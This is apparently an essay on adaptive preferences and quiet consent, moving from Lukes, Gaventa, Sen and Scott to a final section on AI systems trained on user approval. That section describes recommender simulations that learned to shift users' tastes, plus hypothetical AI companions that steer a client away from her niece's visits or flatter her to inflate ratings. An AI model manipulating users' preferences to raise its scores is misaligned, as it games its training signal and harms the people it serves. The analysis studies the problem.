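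Mill writes as if men set out to make women submit willingly, but his explanation doesn't require a plan. Parents who wanted their daughter to marry well would teach her to please a husband, and thousands of such parents could produce the willingness he describes.

Steven Lukes, whose remark on power Elster quotes, made this kind of influence part of a general theory. His *Power: A Radical View*, first published in 1974, argues that political scientists should study power in three dimensions. In the first, one party wins when it openly disagrees with another. In the second, it can keep an issue from coming up for decision. In the third, it shapes what the other party believes and wants, so that no disagreement arises. Lukes thinks power is most effective when it is hardest to observe.

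Suppose the care service has a clients' committee. The managers exercise the first kind of power if they outvote the clients on a motion to restore visits, and the second if they restrict the agenda to food and equipment. They exercise the third if the way they run the service leads clients to think of company as something lucky people get from their families, rather than something a care service owes anyone. Machine companions that talk to clients every day could spread this idea more effectively than any newsletter. In the first case the defeat would appear in the minutes, and in the second a client might remember being told that her item was out of order, but in the third there would be no incident to record.

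Lukes's theory needs a standard for what people's interests are. He holds that one party exercises power over another by affecting it in a way contrary to its interests, but in the third dimension of power the stronger party has influenced what the weaker one thinks its interests are. The usual answer is that people's real interests are what they would choose if they were free of the other party's power. This is as hard to check as Khader's similar condition about what someone would have wanted in good circumstances, and critics can too easily fill in the answer from their own opinions. The claim that a contented group is under someone's power explains nothing unless someone can say what would count against it.

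### A quiet valley in Appalachia

John Gaventa, a student of Lukes, tried to address this difficulty with a case study. *Power and Powerlessness* (Gaventa 1982) examines the Clear Fork Valley, a coal-mining area on the border of Kentucky and Tennessee. British owners controlled much of the land and its minerals, and the residents were poor. Gaventa wanted to know why the valley was so quiet when one might expect an uprising.

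He studied local elections, where residents who depended on powerful people for work or housing did little to challenge them. He also studied the miners' union, where members in the valley largely stayed loyal to a national leadership that reformers accused of corruption. In both cases people could have voted against those who seemed to be exploiting them, but did not.

Gaventa explained this with all three of Lukes's dimensions of power. In Gaventa's summary, elites shaped decisions about resources to their advantage, used their position to keep key issues off the agenda, and instilled a sense of powerlessness and acceptance. The three dimensions reinforce one another. People who keep losing stop trying, which lets the powerful put more effort into keeping issues off the agenda and presenting their position as natural.

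Silence alone does not show whether people agree or have been kept quiet. According to an unsigned summary of the first chapter of *Power and Powerlessness* on Knowt, Gaventa proposed several ways to tell the two apart. Researchers can trace how the apparent agreement arose, watch what people do when the powerful are weakened or outside help arrives, and compare groups that are equally deprived but live under different power relations. If they find no mechanism by which power produced the quiet, and no sign that people would act differently without that power, they should conclude that the agreement may be genuine. The theory can therefore be refuted, at least in principle.

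The valley's history supports part of Gaventa's explanation. Its miners had organised and protested between 1929 and 1933, and their opponents had crushed the protest. The later quiet followed this defeat, so it is unlikely that people there had simply never minded. Two large community organisations later grew out of small groups in places that mining companies had tightly controlled. *Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley – Revisited* (Gaventa, 2018) traces them to activists who documented how unequally land was owned and rallied residents around the results. Residents must have known they were poor, but from the ownership records they learned whom they could hold responsible.

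This evidence is stronger for resignation than for contentment. A miner who thinks the company is robbing him and can't be beaten has already named his injury and blamed somebody, and he may protest as soon as protest looks possible. To show that power had also changed what the miner wanted or thought fair, Gaventa would need evidence of what the miner believed while he was quiet. Gaventa's third dimension of power includes both a sense of powerlessness and acceptance of an unjust order, but someone can easily feel powerless without accepting the order. Gaventa has since accepted part of the political scientist James Scott's objection that a study of quiet people may overlook resistance they hide from researchers.

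### Contentment by design

Real societies influence people's wants clumsily and incompletely, but the world government in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932) does it thoroughly. It grows people in bottles and fits them to the work they will do. Technicians deprive the lowest caste of oxygen before birth so that its members will lack the intelligence to find menial work dull. Nurses give babies of another low caste electric shocks when they reach for books and flowers. Recorded voices tell sleeping children that they are lucky to belong to their caste, since those above work too hard and those below are stupid. Adults who are still unhappy can take a drug called soma.

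These measures block every step from a wrong to a complaint. The treatment of embryos and babies removes wants that might later be frustrated, so most workers have no loss to name. The lessons during sleep stop comparisons between castes from leading to blame. When a riot breaks out anyway, the police spray the crowd with soma vapour, and the government sends persistent dissenters to remote islands.

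Hardly any of this is adaptation in Elster's sense, because Huxley's menial workers never wanted anything else. Elster's condition on reversals cannot apply either, because the workers have no earlier ranking to compare with their present one. Khader's question about what a person would have wanted in better conditions is also hard to answer, because better conditions before birth would have given the worker a different mind. Some philosophers would doubt that someone with that mind would still be the same person.

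In *Brave New World*, the only people who object are citizens whose conditioning hasn't fully worked and John, who grew up outside the system and has read Shakespeare. John claims the right to be unhappy. Mustapha Mond, one of the world's ten Controllers, has also read the forbidden books and knows what people have given up, but he thinks stability and happiness are worth it. They disagree about what is good for people, and asking the workers wouldn't settle it, because the workers would say they were happy.

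The care service is far less thorough, and its present clients can remember having visitors. But someone who joins it fifty years from now may never have known an old person who had visitors. She would have no earlier preference to recover and, unless somebody told her about the visits, no reason to think anything was missing.

The table lists the main obstacles at each step, with the answer a person would probably give if someone asked whether she was content.

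| Step | What stops it | Would she report being content? |
|---|---|---|
| Naming | She does not know about the injury | Often, until she finds out |
| Naming | Her expectations have adapted | Yes, sincerely |
| Naming | No shared concept describes the wrong | Usually not, though she may be unable to say why |
| Blaming | She blames herself or bad luck | Often not, but she would not say that anyone had wronged her |
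| Blaming | The people she compares herself with have no more than she does | Often, at least about her share |
| Blaming | She is motivated to see the arrangement as fair | Perhaps, though she may defend it and still be unhappy |
| Claiming | She leaves instead of complaining | No, but surveys of those who stay will miss her |
| Claiming | She is afraid to speak | Yes in public, but not if she trusts that her answer is confidential |
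| Claiming | Listeners do not believe her | No, but they may not record what she says |
| All three | Others designed her wants and beliefs from the start | Yes, sincerely |

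## Evidence on whether silent people are content or only quiet

The usefulness of a confidential survey to the care service's managers depends on how many of their quiet clients are afraid to complain and how many have adapted. Researchers have studied both kinds of silence in other groups.

### The widows of Singur

Sen's example of the Bengal widows comes from a survey by the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health in Singur, a rural area near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. The figures appeared in Lal and Seal's *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944* (1949), and Sen made them well known in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985). In Sen's account, 48.5 per cent of widowers said they were ill or in "indifferent" health, but only 2.5 per cent of widows did. For indifferent health alone, the figures were 45.6 per cent of widowers and no widows.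 Sen thought widows were generally the more deprived group, so he took the gap to show that widows had learned to expect little.

Subtracting one set of figures from the other leaves 2.9 per cent of widowers and 2.5 per cent of widows who called themselves ill, so almost the whole gap is in the vaguer category. This fits Sen's reading, since people have more room to decide what counts as indifferent health. But a rate of exactly zero among widows also suggests that the survey may have collected answers poorly. In many Indian surveys one member of a household answers for the others, and a brother-in-law might mention a widow's fever but not her constant tiredness. A widow who answered for herself may have found the question odd. In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, Sen (1987) discusses the observation that a typical rural Indian woman, asked about her own welfare, might find the question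 unintelligible or answer it for her family.

The widowers may also have been an unusually unhealthy group. Jensen (2005), in *Caste, Culture, and the Status and Well-Being of Widows in India*, cites a United Nations estimate from rural Mysore that 60 per cent of widowers but only 10 per cent of widows remarried. Suppose that 20 in every 100 people of each sex are in poor health when they lose their spouse, and that only healthy people remarry. Then 20 of the 40 remaining widowers (50 per cent) would be in poor health, compared with 20 of the 90 remaining widows (about 22 per cent). Remarriage could therefore explain why so many widowers complained, but not why hardly any widows did.

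Later evidence supports Sen's assumption that widows are deprived, although it compares them with wives rather than widowers. In a 2002 survey, Jensen found that spending per person was 20 to 25 per cent lower for widows. Widows were thinner than other women of their caste in the highest castes, but not in the lowest. Bandyopadhyay and Maity (2021), in *Widowhood and Consumption of Private Assignable Goods*, found that households with a widow spent less on each woman's clothes but no less on each man's. The difference was greatest in better-off homes, so poverty is unlikely to explain it.

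The Singur figures are a good reason not to rely on what widows say about their health, but they don't show that the widows were content. Sen himself says that deprived people may keep quiet because they are used to inequality, unaware that things could change, hopeless, resigned, or willing to accept the established order as legitimate. A hopeless widow and one who thinks her treatment is right would give the same answer when asked about their health.

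### Reported illness in Kerala and Bihar

Sen (2002) later made a similar comparison between Indian states in *Health*, which contrasts a patient's own view of her health with a doctor's. People in Kerala live longer and are more literate than people in any other state, yet they report by far the most illness. People in Bihar have shorter lives and much worse medical care, and they report the least. Americans report more of the same illnesses than even Keralans do. Sen's explanation is that education and access to doctors help people recognise an illness, while people without them may take a treatable condition to be a natural part of life.

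Keralans may also have more illness to report, because more of them live long enough to develop chronic diseases. In *Morbidity in India since 1944*, Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap (2017) found that poor and uneducated Indians reported more illness than their richer neighbours in a 2014 national survey. We might expect the reverse if low expectations kept people from noticing illness. They also describe an earlier analysis in which people with no formal education had about 1.5 times the odds of reporting an illness.

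Poor people can report more illness than rich people within each state even when the less healthy state reports less overall. Suppose 12 per cent of poor people and 8 per cent of rich people in Bihar, the less healthy state, report an illness, compared with 30 and 20 per cent in Kerala. The poor in Bihar might still be leaving out most of their illnesses. The 2014 finding shows only that low expectations don't hide enough illness to reverse the difference between rich and poor.

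Jyani, Prinja and colleagues (2023), in *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?*, tried to separate health from expectations by asking 2,311 Indian adults about the same imaginary conditions. Each person said how many years in perfect health would be as good as ten years with, for example, severe pain. Someone who answered six gave the condition a value of 0.6. Wealth and education did not affect these values once the researchers allowed for other differences. People who already had an ailment rated the same conditions as worse than healthy people did, the opposite of what we would expect if they had adapted. Answers did vary by state, the comparison that interested Sen. The exercise also described each condition to people, so it could not test whether they would notice an illness of their own.

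Medical tests can show how much illness people fail to notice. *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India* (Onur and Velamuri, 2018) compared people's reports with their own diagnostic results and found that self-reports substantially understated both hypertension and lung disease. But high blood pressure often has no symptoms, so many of these people were unaware of their illness rather than adapted to it. *Measuring the health of the Indian elderly* (Chen and Mahal, 2010) used objective signs of disability and ill health as a check and found that older women perceived their health differently depending on the region they lived in, which is closer to the adaptation Sen described.

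In *Women and Human Development*, Nussbaum describes meeting severely malnourished women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme arrived to raise awareness, they apparently felt no anger about their situation and did not think of themselves as malnourished. Afterward they demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor from the local government. Their earlier contentment seems to have depended on not knowing that life could be different. But the programme also gave them someone to complain to, so some of them may have been unhappy all along and seen no point in saying so.

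### What people get used to

Panel studies, which question the same people every year, can show whether someone's satisfaction recovers after a loss. Their results are less encouraging than the common reading of a famous earlier study. In 1978 Philip Brickman and colleagues compared 22 lottery winners and 29 people paralysed in accidents with a comparison group of 22 others. The accident victims rated their happiness at 2.96 on a scale from 0 to 5, while the comparison group rated theirs at 3.82, yet people still cite the study as proof that we adapt to almost anything.

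Richard Lucas (2007) followed 679 Germans and 272 Britons from before they became disabled until several years afterward. Their life satisfaction fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations, depending on the sample and the severity of the disability, and it recovered little. Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee (2008), using the same British panel, estimated that people recovered between 30 and 50 per cent of the satisfaction they had lost. Barnes disputes that disability itself makes a life worse, and neither result settles the question, because people who become disabled often lose work and friends as well.

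Lucas and colleagues (2004) used 15 years of data on more than 24,000 Germans and found that people's satisfaction fell sharply when they lost their jobs and, on average, did not fully recover even after they found new ones. Andrew Clark and colleagues (2008) compared several life events in 20 years of German data. Their results were consistent with complete adaptation to divorce and the death of a spouse, but they found little sign that men adapted to staying unemployed. Clark, Conchita D'Ambrosio and Simone Ghislandi (2016) studied poverty in almost 54,000 Germans. People were less satisfied when they became poor, and those who stayed poor showed little sign of getting used to it.

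| Loss | Does life satisfaction recover? |
|---|---|
| Death of a spouse | Fully, on average, after some years |
| Disability | Partly or hardly at all, depending on the study |
| Unemployment | Partly at best, and hardly at all for men who stay unemployed |
| Poverty | Hardly at all while it lasts |

Most of the poor and unemployed people in these studies were presumably not protesting, but they told interviewers that they were less satisfied, so their silence was not a sign of contentment. However, because these studies measure change, they are mostly evidence about people who once had something better. They are much weaker evidence about people who have been poor since birth, like those in the village that had lived on 1,500 calories a day for a generation.

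One medical study comes close to testing Elster's idea that people adapt when an option closes. Dylan Smith and colleagues (2009) followed patients after bowel surgery that left them with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which waste passes into a bag. Some could expect surgeons to reverse it later, while for others it was permanent. Over six months, life satisfaction rose among patients with a permanent colostomy but not among those who could expect a reversal. The doctors did not assign patients at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, the result is what we would expect if people keep wanting what they hope to get back, and it suggests that clients who believe their visits might return will be less content than clients who believe they are gone for good.

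### Underpaid and satisfied

For *Relative Deprivation and Working Women* (1982), the psychologist Faye Crosby surveyed about 400 people in Newton, a suburb of Boston. The employed women earned less than men in jobs of similar prestige, but they were about as satisfied with their own pay as the men were. They believed that employers discriminated against women, and they resented it, but few of them thought it had happened to them.

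Comparison groups explain part of this. Suppose a woman earns $16,000, other women in similar jobs earn $15,500 on average, and men earn $21,000. She is slightly ahead if she compares herself with other women, but $5,000 behind if she compares herself with men. In a later study of professional women, Crosby and two colleagues found that those who compared themselves with men were less content.

An experiment by Brenda Major, Dean McFarlin and Diana Gagnon (1984) supports the same conclusion. They asked people to do some work and then decide how much to pay themselves. Women took less than men did, but the difference disappeared when participants could see what others had supposedly taken. This information was enough, without any attempt to change the women's values or encourage them to be brave.

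Discrimination can also be hard to recognise in a single case, because an employer can always say that one woman has less experience or that one man has a harder job. In 1986 Crosby and colleagues gave students figures from an invented company that paid women less than equally qualified men. The students noticed the unfairness more readily when they saw all the figures together than when they saw one pair of employees at a time. A woman in a real company usually knows even less than these students did. Crosby also suspected that people avoid seeing themselves as victims because it is unpleasant and they would have to decide who was to blame.

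This is better evidence of contented silence than the Singur figures, because the women had little reason to lie to a researcher about their pay. But their contentment was limited to their own pay. A manager would have heard few complaints if he had asked each woman whether she was happy with her salary, but many if he had asked whether women were paid fairly.

### Consent as a performance

James Scott, whose objection Gaventa partly accepted, thinks researchers often mistake good acting for contentment. From 1978 to 1980 he did fieldwork in a Malaysian rice-growing village he called Sedaka. Farmers had recently begun to hire combine harvesters, which took away much of the work poor families relied on. There was no uprising, and in public the poor were mostly polite to the rich. But Scott lived in the village long enough to hear what they said in private. In *Weapons of the Weak* (1985),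 he describes how the poor mocked rich farmers as misers, stole rice, worked slowly and sometimes sabotaged the machines. Women who transplanted rice tried to boycott farmers who had used a combine, without openly announcing a strike.

In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), Scott turned this into a general argument. He calls what subordinate people say in front of the powerful the public transcript, and what they say among themselves the hidden transcript. A landlord who sees only the public transcript will naturally think his tenants are content, and so will a historian whose records all come from landlords. Scott also distinguishes two explanations for why the poor don't rebel. The "thick" explanation is that they believe the values that justify their low position, and the "thin" one is only that they believe their position is inevitable. He rejects the thick explanation in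 most cases and finds the thin one more plausible, though he has doubts about it too.

Sedaka is strong evidence that politeness can hide resentment, but it may not be typical of deprived communities. Its poor families remembered having more work a few years earlier, so they could compare their present lives with the past. They also judged the rich by standards the rich accepted, such as the duty to be charitable, so they didn't need a new concept to explain what was wrong. The hungry woman in Enoch's example has no memory of better times, and by her community's standards she should eat last.

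Scott allows that people might come to accept subordination if those in power kept them apart and watched them closely, because they would then have nowhere to develop a hidden transcript. He thinks such conditions are rare and has places like prison camps in mind. The care service is much kinder than that, but its clients live alone and talk mostly to machines that the service supplies, so they have few chances to find out whether other clients miss the visits too.

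### What sudden revolts reveal

Timur Kuran's theory explains how private opposition can stay hidden, and he tests it mainly against revolutions that almost nobody expected. In January 1917 Lenin told an audience in Zurich that his generation might not live to see the decisive battles of the coming revolution, and the Tsar fell within weeks. Kuran also discusses the fall of the Shah of Iran in 1979 and of the communist governments of Eastern Europe in 1989. Four months after the Berlin Wall opened, pollsters asked East Germans whether, a year earlier, they had expected a peaceful revolution. Five per cent said yes, 18 per cent said yes but not so quickly, and 76 per cent said it had completely surprised them.

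Kuran argues that millions of people are unlikely to have changed their minds in a few weeks, so many must have been dissatisfied already. Their surprise at the revolution suggests that they hadn't known how many others felt the same. But Kuran also points out that after a revolution, people who supported the old government have good reason to claim that they always hated it. Confidential surveys from before the revolution are therefore better evidence. An East German institute's surveys of young people showed that their attachment to the socialist state was falling well before the protests began.

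Populations that revolted are also a biased sample of quiet populations, because a truly content one would probably never revolt. So Kuran's cases show that a whole country can hide its opposition, but we can't use them to estimate how often quiet people are doing so.

People can misjudge one another's views in less dramatic situations. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2020) found that most young married men they surveyed in Saudi Arabia privately supported women working outside the home, but underestimated how many other men did. When the researchers told some of them the true figure, those men became more willing to sign their wives up for a job-matching service. Months later, their wives were also more likely to have applied for jobs. Learning that their neighbours agreed was enough to change the behaviour of men who already supported women working.

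### Do the worst off defend the system most?

If Scott and Kuran are right, people at the bottom of society often dislike their situation more than they admit. The strongest form of system justification theory predicts almost the opposite. John Jost and colleagues (2003) tested it with five US national surveys. Low-income respondents were more likely than richer ones to think that large differences in pay are needed to make people work hard. Low-income Latinos trusted the government more than high-income Latinos did. Low-income respondents and African Americans were also more willing to limit people's right to criticise the government.

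These answers have other possible explanations. A poor immigrant may trust the US government more than a rich immigrant does because she compares it with the government she left. People with less education tend to agree with survey statements regardless of content, which can look like support for the system. Jost's theory is about what people sincerely believe, but the surveys recorded only what they said, and someone who is afraid of officials might tell a stranger on the telephone that she trusts them.

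Mark Brandt (2013) ran a much larger test, with about 150,000 respondents from long-running American surveys and a survey of 65 countries. He measured status by income, education, class, race and gender, and support for the system by trust in government and confidence in institutions. He found no general tendency for people of low status to show more trust or confidence. Most differences were small, and people of low status often showed less trust or confidence than others.

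Later findings are more mixed. Weiwei Li and colleagues (2020) found in China that people with less income and education justified the system more, but people who felt they had low status justified it less. This suggests that disadvantaged people may defend an arrangement as long as they don't think of themselves as disadvantaged, which is closer to Crosby's finding than to the idea that suffering itself makes people loyal. In a 2019 review, Jost argued that the strong prediction holds only under some conditions, and that the theory as a whole doesn't depend on it. His critics Chuma Owuamalam, Mark Rubin and Russell Spears replied that ordinary group interests can explain much of the remaining evidence, since members of a low-status group may support a system in which they hope to rise.

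The strong version is therefore a poor guide to what most disadvantaged people think. Some sincerely defend arrangements that harm them, but we can't assume they do so because of the harm.

### Separating guarded answers from sincere ones

The best way to find out whether people are hiding their views is to make honesty safer and see whether their answers change. In a list experiment, researchers randomly divide people into two groups and ask each person how many statements on a list are true of her, but not which ones. Both groups get the same list, except that one group's list has an extra, sensitive statement.

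Suppose the care service gives half its clients four harmless statements and asks how many are true of them. The other half get the same four plus "I am unhappy that the visits stopped". If the first group averages 2.1 and the second 2.4, about 30 per cent of clients are unhappy about it. If only 10 per cent say so when a manager asks directly, about another 20 per cent are hiding it. The method needs many people because the harmless statements add noise. With 500 clients in each group and a standard deviation of 1 in their answers, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points either way.

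Graeme Blair, Alexander Coppock and Margaret Moor (2020) combined the results of 30 years of list experiments and found that direct questions usually missed the true figure by less than 10 percentage points. Fear can make the gap much larger. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick (2024) found that over 90 per cent of Chinese respondents supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but only 50 to 70 per cent did in list experiments. Yet people under authoritarian governments aren't always pretending. Timothy Frye and colleagues (2017) used list experiments in Russia in early 2015 and estimated that about 80 per cent of Russians supported Vladimir Putin, within 10 points of the share who said so openly.

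No single rate of guarded silence fits all these cases, but the evidence supports a rough judgment that it is common where speaking is dangerous and probably accounts for a minority of contented answers where speaking is safe. Poor and unemployed people mostly aren't content and will say so if an interviewer asks. Sincere contentment seems most common when people can't easily see what they are missing, as with the women in Newton.

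A list experiment can't show whether a sincere answer comes from adaptation, from ignorance or from a life that is going well. Researchers have to change what people know or can have to separate these explanations, as Major and her colleagues did when they showed women what others were paid.

Of the losses in the German studies, the death of a spouse is the closest to what the care service's clients lost, since both involve losing company. Widowed people's satisfaction returned to its earlier level on average, though some presumably found new company. If the clients' satisfaction recovers in the same way without new company, they will be telling the truth when they say they are satisfied.

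## Why an AI system trained on approval gains by changing what users want

The care service's clients might adapt to their machine companions on their own. But if the company that makes the companions trains them on the ratings clients give at the end of each day, a companion scores higher when its client adapts. It also talks to her for hours every day, so it has many opportunities to encourage her to adapt.

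An AI companion can earn better ratings by serving its client better, for example by remembering her sister's name or letting her finish a story. It can also earn them by making her easier to please. Suppose a client usually rates her companion 7 out of 10 but gives it 5 on the day after her niece comes to tea, because it seems dull by comparison. If the niece comes once a week, the average rating is (6 × 7 + 5) / 7, or about 6.7. If she stops coming, the average rises to 7, although the companion is no better. A companion that changed the subject whenever the client thought of inviting her niece would therefore tend to score higher than one that offered to ring the niece.

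Nobody has to program a companion to do this. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a system tries different actions, and training makes those that led to higher scores more likely. The landlord who reprints whichever newsletter brings in the fewest repair requests gets his results in much the same way. The companion in this example has an influence incentive, meaning it scores best by changing the person who scores it. This describes the scoring and doesn't imply that the companion wants anything.

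The computer scientist Stuart Russell made this argument in *Human Compatible* (2019) about recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts, videos or articles people see. Developers often score these systems by clicks and other signs of engagement. Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, so a system that can change people's tastes may get more clicks by changing them than by satisfying the ones they already have.

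### Recommender systems that change their audience

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) tested Russell's argument with a small simulation. Their system recommends 30 political articles to a simulated user, one at a time, choosing each from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. Clicks determine its score. Citing research on social media, Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that people who see articles from the opposing side become more attached to their own. The most left-wing of their five users starts by clicking on 10 per cent of centrist and right-wing articles and 40 per cent of left-wing ones, a rate that can rise to at most 75 per cent.

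A system that served this user's existing taste would show her 30 left-wing articles and get 12 clicks on average. Suppose, for illustration, that seeing ten right-wing articles raised her click rate for left-wing articles to 75 per cent. A system that showed her those ten first would average one click on them and 15 on the 20 left-wing articles that followed, a total of 16. The trained system learned a strategy of this kind. It first tested left-wing users' tastes, then recommended mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on but which made them more likely to click on the left-wing articles it recommended later. It exploited its influence on every user except the centrist.

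Kasirzadeh and Evans distinguish between a system that could learn to tamper with its users and one that does. A system could learn to tamper if it can change users' opinions and would score higher by doing so. It tampers only if, in at least one situation, it makes a recommendation that it would not have learned from the same training if recommendations had no effect on opinions.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated users whose tastes shift at each step towards those they expect the recommender to satisfy, based on what it has shown them. The users still give some weight to their current tastes. They are close to Elster's fox, except that the recommender controls which options are within reach. The researchers compared a recommender that considered only the user's next choice with one trained to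 maximise engagement over a longer period. The table gives the average total score.

| Preferences used to score the recommendations | Considers only the next choice | Plans further ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Those the user had at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| Those the user started with | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| Those the user would have developed if shown random items | 2.01 | −1.09 |

The recommender that planned ahead did better than the other one when judged by the preferences users ended up with, but its recommendations were worth roughly nothing when judged by the preferences they started with. The care service's two surveys differed in the same way. The other recommender also shifted users' tastes in the same direction, but by less.

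Both teams designed their simulated users so that a system would benefit from influencing them. Carroll and colleagues made users with certain tastes more predictable, so the recommender could do better by moving users towards those tastes, and they acknowledge that real settings may not be like this. The simulations are therefore good evidence that ordinary training can find a way to benefit from influencing users where one exists, but not evidence of how often one exists on real platforms.

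### A model in which the person can change

In the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, a single reward function scores everything the system does, and it never changes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let it change along with the person. They call their model a dynamic reward Markov decision process, and it has five parts:

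- a set of states, which are the external situations that can arise
- a set of cognitive states, which are the states of mind the person can be in, including her preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how she judges the system
- a set of actions the system can take
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next situation and state of mind, given the present ones and the system's action
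- a reward function for each state of mind, which gives the score that the person would assign to each action if she were in that state.

The last part lets us score an action from the point of view of a state of mind the person isn't in. For example, a sober man can say what he would want a friend to do if he were drunk, though he might disagree once he is drunk.

Their main example is Bob, who either holds his original views or is a conspiracy theorist. At each step, a system either shows him conspiracy content, which makes or keeps him a conspiracy theorist, or does nothing, which returns him to his original views or leaves him with them. In each state, Bob scores these actions as follows.

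| | System shows conspiracy content | System does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | −100 | +10 |
| Influenced Bob | +100 | −100 |

Original Bob wants the system never to show him this content, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist, while influenced Bob wants it always shown, even if he were to lose interest. Bob has reversed a strict preference, which Elster's formal condition forbids, but he did so because of what he has seen, not because an option closed. No way of treating him is best by both sets of scores. Carroll and his co-authors call such cases normatively ambiguous, because a designer has to decide whose scores count before she can say what the system should do.

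### Which Bob keeps the score?

Suppose Bob starts with his original views. The designer could score each step as Bob would judge it when that step begins (his current self), after the last step (his final self), or before the first step (his initial self). The table compares a system that does nothing with one that shows Bob conspiracy content at every step. Doing nothing earns 10 points a step under all three rules, because Bob never changes. The horizon is the number of steps over which the system adds up its score. At each horizon shown, no mixture of the two actions scores higher than the better of these two plans.

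| Horizon | Do nothing | Influence, scored by current self | Influence, scored by final self | Influence, scored by initial self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 | 100 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 | 200 | −200 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 | 300 | −300 |
| 4 steps | 40 | 200 | 400 | −400 |

If Bob's current self scores each step, the first exposure loses the system 100 points because original Bob hates it. Each later exposure earns 100 because influenced Bob is now scoring. Over two steps these cancel out and the system does better by leaving him alone, but over three or more it does better by converting him. Original Bob would have a serious complaint, since he scores four steps of exposure at −400. But he scores only the first step, and after that Bob would complain only if the content stopped. Carroll and colleagues think recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning come closest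 to this rule, since every click comes from the user as he is at that moment.

If outcomes are scored by Bob's final preferences, the system gains by converting him even when there is only one step. The original Bob would have the same complaint, but his −100 is left out of the total. On the paper's interpretation, the usual method of training chatbots resembles this rule because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or persuaded them.

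If the system is scored by Bob's initial preferences, it leaves original Bob alone. He would object to that only if he were a conspiracy theorist, and he never becomes one. This seems to be the right result, but it depends on when the system first learns his preferences. If he is already a conspiracy theorist by then, showing him more conspiracy theories earns 100 points a step and doing nothing loses 100. If he later returns to his original views by chance and objects, the system scores highest by exposing him again, which removes the objection. The 2024 paper calls this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again from time to time may not help, because once influenced, he will ask to stay as he is.

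A care service could lock in its clients' wants this way by training new AI companions on what clients said after ten years without visitors. If a client then began to miss people, her companion would score best by talking her out of it.

The initial-self rule can also produce someone who complains constantly and to no effect. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has always wanted to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. Once he becomes one, he hates it and rates his life at −10 per time step. An AI assistant that follows his original ambition will motivate him to become a poet and keep encouraging him to remain one, however often he says he wants to stop.

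One possible defense of the current-self rule assumes that we can add up scores from different states of mind as if they were on one scale, as the cardinal utilitarian did with the care service's two surveys. On this defense, if Bob's scores are accurate, converting him is good for him because 200 points are better than 40. Another of the paper's examples suggests caution. In it, a person would rather the system did nothing, whichever of her two states of mind she is in.

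| | System does nothing | System influences her |
|---|---|---|
| Before influence | 5 | 0 |
| After influence | 25 | 20 |

A user might dislike flattery both before and after she receives it, but rate everything more generously once she has been flattered. If the system's points are her ratings, doing nothing for four steps earns 4 × 5 = 20. Flattering her three times and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 20 + 25 = 65. The system therefore does best by flattering her, even though she never wants it, because flattery raises her later ratings.

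### Why changing the horizon doesn't solve the problem

Under the current-self rule, influencing Bob raised the system's total score only once the horizon reached three steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result about this rule for cases with finitely many situations and two states of mind, where actions have predictable effects and a person who has changed cannot change back. Suppose that changing the person would let the system earn a long-run average score per step that is higher, by any fixed margin, than the best it could earn without changing her. Then, once the horizon is long enough, every policy that maximises the total score will change her.

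The proof relies on the system needing only a limited number of steps to change the person. It loses some fixed number of points, *C*, during those steps, then gains about *b* − *a* points at each step afterward. Over a long horizon of *h* steps, its net gain is roughly (*b* − *a*)*h* − *C*, which is positive once *h* exceeds *C* / (*b* − *a*). For example, if the system loses 1,000 points by changing someone and then gains an extra half-point per step, it recovers the loss after about 2,000 steps. Bob can change back, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover him, but the arithmetic is similar. Compared with doing nothing, the system loses 110 points on the first exposure and gains 90 on each later one.

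Under these conditions, the change raises the total score over a long enough horizon, however much the original person hates it. If her score for the change were a thousand times worse, the system would just need a longer horizon.

Training a system to look only one step ahead removes some of its incentives to influence users, but not all of them. It rules out influence that takes many steps, such as slowly turning a client against her niece, and it can make quicker kinds not worthwhile. But a misleading headline gets an immediate click and only later makes the reader distrust the site, so a recommender that counts only the next click has an incentive to use it. A recommender with a longer horizon might avoid such headlines, and Carroll and his co-authors report that this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. However, a longer horizon might also let a recommender discover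 slower strategies, such as forming addictive habits. In one example that Carroll's team constructed, the system has an incentive to influence the user only at horizons of 6 to 15 steps, so lengthening or shortening the horizon could either remove the incentive or create it.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system effectively looks. According to the same paper, YouTube's recommender in 2016 picked one video at a time, choosing the one with the best predicted watch time for the whole session. If developers keep retraining such a system on the results of its own recommendations, under ideal conditions it ends up behaving as if it had planned the whole session.

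### Eight rules and their costs

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose scores should count. The table shows how a system following each rule would treat Bob if he starts with his original views and the horizon is at least three steps.

| Whose scores count | What happens to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| His current self at each step | Converted | Rewards making people easier to please |
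| His final self | Converted | Ignores everyone he was before |
| His initial self | Left alone | Locks in whatever he wanted when the system met him |
| The selves he would have had without the system | Left alone | Cannot aim to help people develop beyond that, and still makes Derek a poet |
| His current self, but the system must leave his wants to develop as they would have without it | Left alone | Often allows nothing except inaction |
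| His current self, looking one step ahead | Left alone | Allows clickbait, and makes systems less capable |
| One self that the designer selects | Depends on the self | The designer must know which self is right |
| Every self he could become, each of whom must like the result at least as much as inaction | Left alone | Often allows nothing except inaction |

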